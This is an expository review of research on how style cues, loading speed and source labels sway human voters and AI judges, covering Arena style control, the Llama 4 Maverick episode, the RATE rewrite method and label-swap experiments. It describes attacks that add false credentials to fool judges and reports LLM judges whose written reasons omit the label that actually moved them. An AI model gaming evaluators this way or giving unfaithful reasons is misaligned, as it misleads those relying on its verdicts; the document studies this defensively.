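The Arena's regression is close to AlpacaEval's, but their makers interpret them differently. Dubois and colleagues model length as a mediator, while LMSYS calls it a confounder but concedes that the definition is partly open to interpretation.

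When the question is why one model beats another, answer length is a mediator. It can't be a confounder because it can't influence which models answer; the site picks them before either writes anything. When the question is whether length sways voters, the model itself is the confounder, and including β in the regression adjusts for it.

On the mediator reading, the style-controlled score estimates only what share of the votes the model would have won if the two answers had been equal in style. The raw score still correctly measures how often people prefer the model's answers as it actually writes them. This reading doesn't imply that the gap between the two scores is bias.

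LMSYS goes further and treats length as a nuisance that distorts the raw score, so that the controlled score is a better measure of what it calls the model's "intrinsic ability". This follows only if length has nothing to do with ability, but a model that explains a difficult point at the length it needs may be better at answering.

The Arena can compare raw scores fairly because it draws models at random, so no model systematically gets easier questions. But it doesn't randomise answer length, so both readings need the same strong assumption as AlpacaEval's correction, that nothing else affects both an answer's length and the vote.

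### When the same thing makes an answer longer and better

LMSYS gives the example of a model that works through a reasoning question step by step, which makes its answer both longer and better.

Suppose voters care only about whether the answer is right, and a model shows its working on half of its mathematics questions, which makes it right more often on that half. Those answers will be longer and will win more often, so the regression will give length a positive coefficient even though no voter cares about length. The control will then lower the score of any model that usually shows its working. LMSYS describes its analysis as observational for this reason, and said in 2024 that it looked forward to running randomised trials of length and markdown.

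Voters probably also have real preferences about length. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares what people say they value in AI answers with the answers they rate highly. Length carried the most weight in the ratings, although the survey of people's priorities never mentioned it. People who more often asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight, which we wouldn't expect if length merely fooled them. The evidence is mixed, though, because requests made in the same conversation as the ratings showed no detectable association with the weight given to length.

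Zilinskas and colleagues tried to check whether style control brings rankings closer to models' capabilities by comparing their rankings with seven capability benchmarks. If formatting only distorted the votes, removing its effect should have improved the agreement. But the rank correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of capability, fell from 0.717 for the raw ranking to 0.703 after controlling for formatting, and to 0.635 after also controlling for length and language. Formatting control gave a slightly lower correlation on all seven benchmarks, but every uncertainty interval included zero. The comparison therefore gives no evidence that formatting control improves the agreement, and doesn't establish that it reduces it. Benchmarks are also an imperfect standard for chat, since people asking for advice may care about qualities that a mathematics test doesn't measure.

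Intuition isn't a much better guide. On compar:IA's public leaderboard in July 2026, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th. Many people would find the style-controlled ranking more plausible, but Zilinskas and colleagues point out that this expectation comes from prior beliefs and other evaluations. They recommend publishing both rankings, which seems right because the difference between them is informative even when nobody can say which is better.

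### Tone and emoji

Researchers can easily add cues to the method. In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) added the number of emoji and the tone of the answer, which a language model sorted into five categories from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers had a coefficient of 0.029, neutral ones −0.026 and negative ones −0.043. All three are small compared with the coefficient for length, which was 0.238.

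Without controls for length and markdown, the coefficient for a very positive tone was 0.042. Adding those controls reduced it by about a third, much as the list coefficient shrank when LMSYS added length.

Emoji may still matter even though their coefficient was −0.004. They presumably go together with a cheerful tone, and the regression has to split their shared association between the two. Zilinskas and colleagues, who measured emoji but not tone, found that emoji went with 3.3% higher odds of winning even in their fullest regression. Emoji may have been standing in for tone there, but this is only a guess, because the two sites also have different visitors.

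Raw win rates, which don't adjust for which model wrote the answer or how long it was, make tone look more powerful. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. As an exception, very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time. Chen, Chiang and colleagues suggest that this comes from requests such as "Roast me", where the visitor wants the model to be rude.

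A single coefficient for each cue can't represent a preference that depends on the request. Zilinskas and colleagues found the same problem with code blocks, which were associated with 13.1% higher odds of winning on coding questions and 6.1% lower odds on writing tasks. Code blocks appeared to have almost no effect when averaged over all questions. The questions were sorted with keyword rules they hadn't validated, but the direction of both differences is what one would expect.

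### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had tuned for conversation. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that it ranked 2nd on the Arena, and 5th with style control. The site, then called LMArena, published more than 2,000 of the model's battles. The model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model "to optimize for human preference", and that it was changing its policies as a result. The version that Meta had released to the public then entered the ranking in 32nd place.

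Style control lowered the experimental version by only three places, leaving it 27 places above the public one. The two should have ranked close together if Meta's tuning had changed only length and markdown and the control had removed exactly their effect. The comparison is rough, because the public version's 32nd place may be a raw rank, and The Decoder notes that score differences on the leaderboard are often marginal. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the four style features missed most of what the tuning had changed.

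Some of the rest was probably style that the control didn't measure. The experimental Maverick was one of the models that dropped in the ranking when Chen, Chiang and colleagues controlled for emoji and tone as well as length and markdown. But the tuned version may also have given better answers for the people asking, and adding more style features to the control wouldn't show whether it did.

### Waiting time as a style feature

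Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models, launched its own leaderboard in September 2025. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes how people using the company's chat application are sometimes offered a second answer alongside one from the model they are already using, with both models' names hidden. Scale ranks the models with Bradley-Terry and controls for length, markdown and loading time, using the plain difference between the answers in each rather than the Arena's ratio.

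Before any controls, an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro, which writes long answers, from 1st to 4th, while controlling for markdown left it in 1st. OpenAI's o3, whose answers often had no markdown, rose from 9th to 5th under the markdown control but returned to 9th when Scale applied all three controls.

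Loading time had a positive coefficient, so slower answers did better. Scale AI suggests that users may take a longer wait as a sign of more careful thought, but says unobserved confounders could also explain the association. A model that reasons for longer may be slower and also give better answers, in which case controlling for loading time would penalise the reasoning. The version of Claude Opus 4.1 that thinks before answering fell from 2nd to 7th when loading time was controlled.

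### What Arena controls for in 2026

Arena still uses a Bradley-Terry model extended to control for style. In August 2025 it made the version without style control the default on its leaderboard for search-based answers, because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. This implies that style control is the default on the main text leaderboard. Chen, Chiang and colleagues said sentiment control would soon be available for every category, but the changes Arena has announced since July 2025 don't include it.

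The most recent additions to the regression control for a different kind of cue. Since March 2026, Arena has been turning 10% of its one-to-one chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. In May 2026, Arena added a term for each bias.

The left-hand advantage is easier to interpret than the effect of length. If chance decides which model goes on the left, the answers there are no better on average, so position is the only plausible reason for the advantage. Both estimates come from the same regression, but position, unlike length, doesn't depend on who wrote the answer or how good it is.

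### A randomised cue on the French arena

Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that separating bias from quality requires an experiment that varies presentation while keeping content fixed. The French arena, compar:IA, has already run one unintentionally, although it varied how answers reached the screen rather than how they were written. From March 2026, the site stored answers to repeated questions to save money. When a model had already answered a question, the site randomly either had it write a new answer, which appeared gradually, or replayed a stored one, which appeared almost at once.

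Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, used this draw to measure the effect on votes. In 1,005 votes that picked a winner, appearing at once rather than gradually lowered an answer's chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points (standard error 4.4). Among 265 stored texts that had received such votes both ways, the same text won 57% of the time when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. This second comparison wasn't fully randomised, but it rules out differences in wording as the explanation.

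Voters explained their choices as if the content had been different. They were 23 points less likely to call the same text complete when it appeared all at once, and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. So we can't use a voter's stated reason to identify which cue produced the vote. Style control as the Arena introduced it would also miss this effect, because the two versions have the same length, headers, bold type and lists.

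The effect may be a different size in ordinary use. Ten questions accounted for 62% of the answers that could have been replayed, and many of the questions were short, such as one asking for the capital of France. The replayed answer also usually appeared next to one that was still being written, which made the contrast more obvious.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng also tested whether people reward a longer wait, using delays caused by congestion at the companies running the models, which were unrelated to the answers' content. Among answers that appeared gradually, the slower ones did no better in the votes, and the estimates rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 points for a doubling of the wait. The delays weren't randomly assigned, and Scale's users may behave differently from French visitors. Still, the result suggests that Scale's positive coefficient for loading time reflects which models are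 slow, or what they do with the time, more than any effect of waiting on the voter.

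## How can one cue be edited out without changing anything else?

The French arena could show voters the same text in two ways because the cue lay in how the answer reached the screen. Length, headings and tone are part of the text, so testing them requires an edited second version of the answer. The edit may also alter things besides the intended cue, which are called off-target changes. A good test keeps these changes small and cancels out as much of the remainder as possible.

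Researchers use three kinds of edit. A mechanical edit follows a fixed rule, such as deleting all markdown symbols. A paraphrase rewords the whole answer. In a targeted rewrite, researchers instruct a language model to change one attribute and leave everything else alone.

| Edit | What it removes | What it leaves | What it may damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripping markdown | Headings, bold type, list markers | Every word, and so the tone and the information | Structure that helps the reader, especially in tables and code |
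| Cutting to equal length | The extra length | Wording and layout of the part that remains | Facts and conclusions in the part that goes |
| Paraphrasing everything | Particular phrases, typos, quirks of wording | The broad meaning | Exact terms, length, the writer's own style |
| Rewriting one attribute | The chosen cue, if the rewriter succeeds | Whatever the rewriter doesn't touch | Almost anything, often without a visible sign |

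### Mechanical edits

Stripping markdown is the easiest edit to check. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in markdown and then make a plain version of each by deleting only the markup. A program confirmed that no markdown remained in the plain versions, and a manual audit of 50 random pairs found no loss of information. A word-by-word comparison of the two versions would catch any reworded sentences that these checks could miss. Even with identical wording, the plain version may be harder to read, so these pairs still need a comparison with human readers like the one Soumik ran.

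Cutting an answer to length is riskier. If the attacked answer has 400 words and the plain one has 250, deleting the last 150 words will probably delete the conclusion. Padding the plain answer avoids this, but it tests whether length is sufficient for the gain, not whether it is necessary. The padding also has to add words without adding information. Hu and colleagues did that by repeating whole answers, but a judge may penalise the repetition itself. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) used GPT-4o to make answers about 50% longer, with an instruction to introduce no new facts or arguments. The instruction allows extra examples that restate existing points, but an example that contains no new fact is hard to write.

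A benchmark's makers can select pairs by length instead of editing answers, but this can introduce a bias toward short answers. RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two answers, has a length control that keeps the better answer no longer than the worse one. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, point out that the shorter answer was then the right choice in 59.7% of pairs, so a judge that simply preferred short answers would beat chance.

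### Paraphrasing the whole answer

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered questions and answer pairs from RewardBench in 28 ways that should preserve the meaning, or at least which answer is better. Some alterations put spaces around punctuation, some imitate typing errors, and one has a language model reword the question and both answers. Wu and colleagues then measured how often ten leading reward models still preferred the better answer.

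They looked mainly at rankings because few edits are entirely harmless. Putting an answer in quotation marks keeps its meaning but arguably worsens its style, so a lower score would be fair. If both answers get quotation marks, both suffer equally and the ranking shouldn't change. The same idea works for an attack. Writing P for the paraphrase and J for the judge's score:

gain after paraphrasing = J(P(attacked answer)) − J(P(plain answer))

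If paraphrasing costs every answer half a point, the half point drops out of the difference.

In RewardBench's mathematics problems, every correct answer puts its final result in a box, and every wrong answer puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two layouts, a reward model's accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%. Swapping the layouts is a better test here than removing them, because both answers still have a normal layout, so generally worse presentation can't explain the fall. The model still did better than chance at 73%, so it wasn't relying on the layout alone.

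Paraphrasing with no instruction to change any particular cue also changed verdicts. A reward model that Wu and colleagues trained in the standard way lost about 5 points of accuracy on ordinary chat and on reasoning problems, 7 on harder chat questions and 12 on safety questions. If a rewrite that targets a cue lowers accuracy by 5 points, the rewording may account for the whole drop.

Some of the loss may also come from poor paraphrases. Wu and colleagues checked the paraphrases' meaning only on a small scale, and in one published example an eight-word answer grew to fourteen words. A paraphrase also replaces the writer's style with the rewriter's. That could matter with judges like the reward models Fein and colleagues studied, which were biased towards the styles of particular language models. And a paraphrase changes many features of the wording at once, so it can't show which of them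 the judge was rewarding.

### Checking that the meaning survived

A change in score after an edit is evidence of a flaw only if the edit didn't change the answer's quality. The size of the edit is a poor guide to whether it did. Chen and colleagues study scientific claims, where changing "in this basin" to "in all basins" alters two words but makes the claim far broader. Rewriting a whole paragraph can leave its claims intact. For some alterations, Wu and colleagues required a score of at least 0.7 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. That threshold rules out drastic changes but might well allow the two-word edit.

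Tone is hard to edit for the same reason. Adding words such as "may" to make an answer sound less confident also weakens its claims, since "the method may improve performance" is a weaker claim than "the method improves performance". Chen and colleagues deliberately leave hedging out of their list of harmless edits. A test that removes a confident tone should therefore keep the claims equally strong, perhaps by deleting boasts and leaving the factual sentences alone.

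The judge under test is a bad choice for checking whether an edit preserved the meaning, because an unchanged verdict is weak evidence that it did. The seven judges that Chen and colleagues tested kept their verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of edits that altered a claim. Chen and colleagues had people decide which edits altered a claim, and they used three different families of models to write the edits, verify them and judge the results.

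In *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), two annotators compared 320 research ideas with restyled versions. They assessed whether each pair had the same scientific substance, seemed equal in quality, and differed mainly in style. Assessing quality separately is useful because an edit can preserve every fact and still make a text harder to read.

Automatic checkers can handle more examples, but they need testing too. Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, study judges that rate how well a model has edited an image, and they add cues such as stickers and captions. They ran their checkers on images with no added cue to measure false alarms. To test whether the checkers could detect real damage, they also used images where they had deliberately blurred or partly undone the edit. For text, one could delete a fact and see whether the checker detects the change. Human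 annotators also looked at 30 examples for each of ten cues, but the standard was lenient. A cue failed only if an annotator answered "Yes" when asked whether it had changed the edit, so "Slightly" counted as a pass.

### Placebo edits

Even a careful edit may move the score for reasons unrelated to the cue. A placebo edit, which leaves the cue in place, estimates how much:

effect of the cue = drop after removing it − drop after the placebo edit

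Suppose an attacked answer scores 7, and a rewriter turns its headings into ordinary sentences. The score falls to 6.1. The rewriter then goes back to the original and rewords a similar amount of text as a placebo, keeping the headings, and this version scores 6.5. Removing the headings lowered the score by 0.9 points and the placebo lowered it by 0.5, so the headings account for about 0.4.

*Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) uses a clean version of this design, though it doesn't study judges. In the systems it studies, one language model rewrites retrieved documents and another answers a question from the rewritten text. The experiment tests whether rewriting helps because the rewritten text contains the right answer. The removal edit replaces that answer with a placeholder, and the placebo edit puts the same placeholder over a different stretch of text. The placeholder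 itself may confuse the second model, but it appears in both versions, so its general effect cancels when the two are compared.

The right placebo depends on the cue. If the test cuts 150 words, the placebo could replace 150 words with others that carry the same information. Deleting bold type would be a poor placebo in a test of headings, because the judge may reward bold type too.

Random edits are a convenient but weaker placebo. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025), a simple classifier applied to a language model's internal activity rated 14.8% of test prompts as resembling real use. That rose to 26.4% after the prompts were rewritten to be more realistic, but only to 15.1% after random changes to the sentences, so changing the text was evidently not enough to cause the larger rise. However, the targeted rewrites were also about 6% shorter than the originals and, unlike the random changes,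 had been optimised. Rewrites optimised equally hard for a neutral goal would have been a closer match.

A zero-size edit is also useful, because many judges give different scores when they see the same thing twice. Huang and colleagues ran a sham condition, with the cue at zero strength, and repeated some of the ordinary evaluations. One of their measures is the average size of the change in a rating out of 10, whether up or down, so random variation alone makes it greater than zero. With Gemini 3.5 as the judge, adding a caption to the image moved the rating for following instructions by 1.78 points on average, barely above the noise level of 1.75 from the sham condition. With Kimi K2.5, a small sticker moved the same rating by 1.05 points against a sham level of 0.27, which is much better evidence that the judge responds to the sticker.

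### RATE, which rewrites every answer twice

A rule can delete headings but can't remove a negative tone, so many cues need a targeted rewrite by a language model. These rewrites often change more than the cue. *VoirDire* (2026) reuses a set of GPT-4 rewrites meant to give answers rich formatting, and notes that they can also rephrase or expand the answers. One rewrite of an explanation of night and day adds a heading, bold type and emoji, but also drops the opening question.

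The Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator (RATE), which Reber and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, cancels some of these changes by sending every answer through the rewriter twice. The steps are as follows:

1. Label each answer y with W = 1 if it has the cue and W = 0 if it doesn't.
2. Have a language model rewrite the answer so that it has the opposite label. Re(y, 0) is the version without the cue, and Re(y, 1) is the version with it.
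3. Have the same model rewrite that version to restore the original label.
4. Score both rewrites, and subtract the score of the one without the cue from the score of the one with it.
5. Average these differences over all the answers.

The original answer's score plays no part in the result, whereas the naive estimate, the simple comparison of answers with and without the cue, uses only the originals. The two methods based on rewriting calculate a difference for each answer (R is again the reward, and the formulas omit the prompt):

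| Method | Difference when the answer has the cue (W = 1) | Difference when it lacks the cue (W = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Single rewrite | R(y) − R(Re(y, 0)) | R(Re(y, 1)) − R(y) |
| Double rewrite (RATE) | R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) | R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) |

Reber and colleagues illustrate the problem with a cue that a reward model should ignore, which is whether a film review starts with a vowel. They put typos into 30% of the words, but only in reviews that start with a vowel. They then asked GPT-4o to change how each review started. It also corrected the typos, although nobody had asked it to. These are the rewards for two of the reviews:

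| Review | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

Comparing the two originals gives −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4, which makes starting with a vowel look like a serious fault. For the first review, a single rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which is the effect of the typos, not the vowel. The double rewrite gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, because both versions have correct spelling.

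The second review had no typos to correct, so a single rewrite gives 0 and the double rewrite gives −0.1. The first rewrite still made an off-target change, turning the reviewer's girlfriend into an ex-girlfriend. The second rewrite kept the "ex-", so both versions that RATE compares contain that change.

A test to diagnose an attack uses the attacked answers, which already have the cue. The rewriter removes the cue and then puts it back, and the test compares the restored version with the one that lacks it. The restored version is a placebo edit, because it has been through the rewriter but has the cue. Rewriting is also cheap. Reber and colleagues spent about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

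### The two assumptions

The cancellation follows from a short calculation. Suppose the reward is A + B, where A depends on the cue and on everything the rewriter never touches, and B depends on the things it may change by accident, such as spelling. If the accidental changes have the same average effect in both rewrites, then

expected difference = (A with the cue + average B) − (A without the cue + average B) = A with the cue − A without the cue

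This relies on two assumptions. First, the off-target changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, so GPT-4o is as likely to fix typos when it adds the cue as when it removes it. Second, the off-target changes add to the reward without interacting with the cue. If fixing typos raised the reward more for long answers than for short ones, for example, part of that difference would count as an effect of length. Reber and colleagues prove that the method works under these conditions, but they don't claim that every rewriter and reward model meets them.

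The first assumption is doubtful for length. A rewriter that lengthens an answer tends to add facts, and one that shortens it tends to drop them. The longer version has more information either way, so double rewriting doesn't remove the effect of the extra information. The assumption also implies that a second rewrite is no different from a first. If each rewrite makes the text a little tidier, double rewriting won't cancel that change either.

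Removing a cue also seems harder than adding one. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), GPT-5-mini gave direct rewrites an average of 9.38 out of 10 when they added an attribute but 7.97 when they removed one. GPT-4.1-mini gave them 9.44 and 8.43. The paper's own method, which guides the rewriter with evidence, raised the removal score to 9.32 with GPT-5-mini as grader and 9.19 with GPT-4.1-mini. These grades come from language models and don't show whether a poor rewrite left some of the cue behind or changed too much else. Either fault would hurt cue ablation, which depends on removal.

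Other researchers make two opposite rewrites of the same original. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) compares a positive and a negative version of a manuscript from the same rewriter, and *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) compares a lengthened answer with a shortened one. Each version has been rewritten once, so tidying that builds up with each rewrite is less of a problem, but changing the length can still add or remove facts. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses rewrites in both directions to learn a separate measure of what all rewrites have in common, alongside its measures of the named cues.

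Sometimes the rewriter doesn't do the task. In one sentiment example from Reber and colleagues, the original answer asks what the user means by "task rabbit", while the supposedly more positive version explains the service. Other texts have no sentiment to reverse. GPT-4o twice rewrote a neutral question about folding clothes, and the result contained the words "annoyingly" and "frustratingly". Reber and colleagues read samples to find such cases and revise the instructions, and they acknowledge that the quality of a rewrite is ultimately a subjective judgement.

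They also suggest a numerical check. If the rewriter changed only the cue, restoring it should return the rewards to their original distribution. In their sentiment test it didn't, which shows that the rewriting had made other changes. A rewrite can pass this check despite making other changes, because their effects on the rewards can cancel out.

### Tests where the right result is known

Reber and colleagues tested RATE on real reviews to which they had added an artificial correlation. As they misspelled a larger share of the words in reviews that started with a vowel, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative. RATE's estimate stayed near zero, as it should.

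The second test replaced the reward model with a classifier that decides whether a film review is positive. Length should have little effect on that decision. The researchers resampled about 9,000 reviews, starting with equal numbers of long and short reviews among both the positive and the negative ones, and ending with a set in which all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones short. The naive estimate rose and fell with the correlation between length and sentiment in the data. The single-rewrite estimate was near zero but drifted downwards, while RATE's stayed the same.

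The third test used HelpSteer, a dataset of answers that people have scored for helpfulness and complexity. The true effect of helpfulness on the reward was unknown, but it shouldn't depend on how many of the helpful answers are also complex. As Reber and colleagues strengthened the correlation between helpfulness and complexity, the naive estimate grew, while RATE's stayed nearly constant. The single-rewrite estimate was only somewhat less stable than RATE's.

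These results show that a second rewrite removes errors that a single one leaves in. They are less reassuring about length and information. GPT-4o fixes typos in nearly every rewrite, so the typo test satisfies the first assumption almost by design. A sentiment classifier presumably doesn't score an answer higher for containing more facts, so the second test couldn't show whether the longer versions had added facts.

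### Does length bias shrink?

Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to several of the top reward models on RewardBench at the time. The naive estimates were much larger than RATE's for length, complexity and helpfulness, but smaller for sentiment. The researchers suggest that the reported "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive comparisons. One of the models, from NCSOFT, was meant to correct several biases of an earlier model, including length bias. Its improvement on length looks smaller under RATE, and the correction may have made it penalise complexity.

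The estimated effect of length shrinks with the double rewrite in the published samples, which include rewards for eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations. With a single rewrite, the longer version scores higher in all eight, by 0.019 on average, where typical rewards are around 0.1. With the double rewrite, the average difference is 0.002, and the shorter version scores higher in three of the eight. One original answer is an untidy list of the advantages of solid-state drives. Lengthening it raised its reward by 0.040, but shortening it again lowered the reward by only 0.010, probably because the shorter version kept the neater layout from the first rewrite.

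Eight answers are far too few to measure anything, but this one suggests another reason for the shrinkage. The re-shortened list still had explanations that the original lacked, so the two rewrites may have differed less in length than the original and the first rewrite did. The instructions specify only "longer" or "shorter", not by how much. A smaller change in length would produce a smaller effect even if the reward model's preference for length were as strong as the naive estimate implied. Reporting the word counts of both rewrites, or the effect per hundred words, would help separate the two reasons.

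The reward models in that study are also old. The newer ones that Fein and colleagues tested on mathematics often penalised extra length, so a finding about length in one generation of reward models may not apply to the next.

### Comparing the rewrites with human preferences

RATE measures what a judge responds to, but responding to a cue is a flaw only if the judge responds more than quality warrants. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore used RATE's double rewriting to compare judges with people on five cues: length, lists, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each cue, three people compared the two versions of each of 100 answers, and the majority decided which was better. Four reward models and three language-model judges compared the same pairs.

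Bharadwaj and colleagues report the skew, which is how often a judge prefers the version with more of the cue, and the miscalibration rate, which is how often its choice differs from the human majority. Lists had the highest skew of the five cues, with the reward models preferring the version with lists 89.5% of the time. But people had about the same preference, and the models disagreed with them on only about 15% of these pairs. For vagueness and jargon, the models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. The average miscalibration rate across all the cues was 39.4%.

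In the same comparison, the language-model judges preferred the flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, against about 50% for people. The reward models' preference for flattery was close to the human one. A diagnosis of an attack on one kind of judge therefore may not apply to another.

Some of the disagreement counted in miscalibration rates will be noise, because a majority of only three voters per pair is uncertain. The rate for lists is also low partly because the judge and the humans each chose the list about nine times in ten, so they could have disagreed on at most about a fifth of the pairs. Comparing the judge's skew with the humans' is less sensitive to these problems, though it can hide cases where the two prefer the cue equally often but on different pairs.

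Some rewrites changed more than the intended cue. In the published example for length, a sentence about the benefits of exercise is lengthened by adding jogging and cycling, a recommended 30 minutes a day and a remark about cortisol, so it also gains information and jargon. If a rewriter later shortens it by removing those details, the two versions that the judge compares differ in length, jargon and detail, and a preference for the longer one could be for any of the three. The human votes help to show whether the judge's preference is excessive, but not which cue it is for.

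## What can be learned by switching a label while the answer stays the same?

Some cues are separate from the answer's text, such as a note about who wrote it, when they wrote it, or how confident they are. A tester can add such a label, remove it, or swap it with the other answer's label. The answer's facts and wording stay the same, so if the verdict changes by more than it would on a repeat run, the label is responsible.

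Some attacks only add a label, such as a false claim that an expert wrote the answer. Deleting the label restores the original answer exactly, so the test removes the suspected cue and changes nothing else. For attacks that work through the answer's text, label tests give only indirect evidence.

### Five conditions

Tapwal had five small language models choose the better of two summaries of the same document, under five conditions:

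| Condition | What the judge sees | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | The two summaries without labels | The baseline |
| Truth | The source of each summary | Against Blind, the whole effect of showing these labels |
| Flip | The same labels, swapped | Against Truth, the effect of which summary has which label |
| Placebo | Badges that look credible but carry no information | Against Blind, the effect of having any label at all |
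| Reveal-After | Swapped labels, then the true ones after the verdict | Against the first verdict, the judge's readiness to revise |

In most of the tests, one language model wrote both summaries, so neither should have been better on average. But one summary was labeled as the work of a language model and the other as the work of older software that extracts sentences, so even the "true" labels were wrong about one of them.

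Comparing Truth with Blind seems the obvious test, but it combines two effects. Suppose the judge picks summary 1 in a share b of cases without labels. Having labels at all adds p, and the language-model label adds m when summary 1 has it and subtracts m when summary 2 has it. Then

share with true labels = b + p + m

share with swapped labels = b + p − m

so m is half the difference between the two shares, and p is their average minus b. These are the shares of 1,000 comparisons in which each judge chose summary 1:

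| Judge | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 100% | 80% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 86% | 76% | 68% |
| Mistral 7B | 55% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 46% | 75% | 75% | 23% |
| Zephyr 7B | 51% | 100% | 100% | 92% |

For Gemma, m is 10 points and p is 36. For Qwen, m is 0 and p is 29. Mistral and Zephyr chose summary 1 every time under both labellings, so the ceiling would hide any effect of the label's meaning.

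The judges mostly kept choosing summary 1 after its label was swapped, which counts against the idea that they favour summaries with a language-model label. Someone who ran only the first two conditions would have concluded that all five judges do. A preference for whichever summary comes first would explain the judges' choices, but Tapwal reports randomising the order, so the reason isn't clear.

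These results need caution because Tapwal gives no confidence intervals and calls the judges' anchoring to swapped labels strong in one place and negligible in another. A separate breakdown also lists shifts of 21 to 25 points where the counts above imply 26 to 49.

In the Reveal-After condition, the judges changed between 76% and 85% of their verdicts once they saw the true labels. Mistral and Zephyr changed 76% and 82% of theirs, even though they had chosen summary 1 every time under both labellings. They may have been responding to the arrival of new information after the first verdict rather than to what the labels said. Showing the same labels a second time would have tested this.

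Testing labels on a pair of identical texts can also mislead. When the two summaries were identical, the judges called a tie about 98% of the time despite the different labels. A label may sway a judge only when the texts differ enough to support a preference. Scoring one answer at a time avoids this problem because the judge never sees the two copies together.

### Dates and credentials

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, used 100 pairs of explanations from ELI5 and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. After each pair, they added a sentence about each text that gave either its source (human, expert, language model or unknown) or its date (1950 or 2025). GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged every pair with the labels both ways round.

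GPT-4o chose the first explanation 72% of the time when it was labeled 2025 and the other was labeled 1950, but only 42% when the labels were swapped, a shift of 30 points. Its shift on stories was 16 points. Gemini's shifts were 16 points on explanations and 4 on stories, though the 4-point shift could easily be chance with only 100 pairs. Both judges also preferred stories with a human label to those with a language-model label, by 16 points for GPT-4o and 22 for Gemini. The "expert" label, which the researchers tried only with GPT-4o on explanations, beat "unknown" by 18 points.

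These shifts are net figures, although the paper defines them as the proportion of verdicts that flip. If 30 of 100 verdicts move towards the newer date and none move away, the net shift is 30 points. If 40 move towards it and 10 move away, the net shift is still 30 points, but the labels changed 50 verdicts.

Swapping labels without an unlabelled baseline also doesn't measure the effect of having labels at all. The published rates suggest that this effect can be large. Gemini chose the first story 82% of the time when the labels were "human" and "unknown", but about 56% of the time when they were "language model" and "unknown", averaged over both ways of assigning each pair of labels to the stories. Which story had which label can't explain the difference, because each average weights both assignments equally.

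Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the experiment to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The two papers share three authors and their GPT-4o figures nearly match, so the second is not an independent replication. On stories, for example, Claude 3 Haiku favoured the 2025 label by 71 points, and Qwen3-235B favoured "educated" over "uneducated" authors by 74. Gender labels moved verdicts by no more than 6 points, with no consistent preference.

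Whether a shift in the judge's verdict reveals a flaw depends on what a reader could normally infer from the label. A date of 1950 is a fair reason to doubt a medical explanation, so a judge that gives the date some weight may be behaving sensibly. The same date is a much weaker reason to prefer one short story to another.

### Judges rarely name the label that moved them

Both papers also counted how often a judge's written reason mentioned the label. In *The Silent Judge* the answer was never, for either judge under any label. The judges explained their choices by qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness. The six judges in *The Judge Who Never Admits* varied more, as these examples show:

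| Judge | Label | Texts | Net shift (points) | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Education | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | Date | Explanations | 30 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Date | Explanations | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date | Explanations | 32 | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Ethnicity | Explanations | 0 | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | Ethnicity | Explanations | −3 | 46% |

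A tester who relied on the judges' written reasons would wrongly conclude that dates don't affect Claude 3 Haiku, and would suspect Qwen3-235B of preferring one ethnicity even though swapping the ethnicity barely changed its verdicts. The tester also can't assume that a judge's reasons will mention a cue on one task because they mention it on another. Qwen mentioned the date in 57% of its reasons on explanations but 5% on stories, although the date shifted its verdicts by similar amounts (32 and 29 points).

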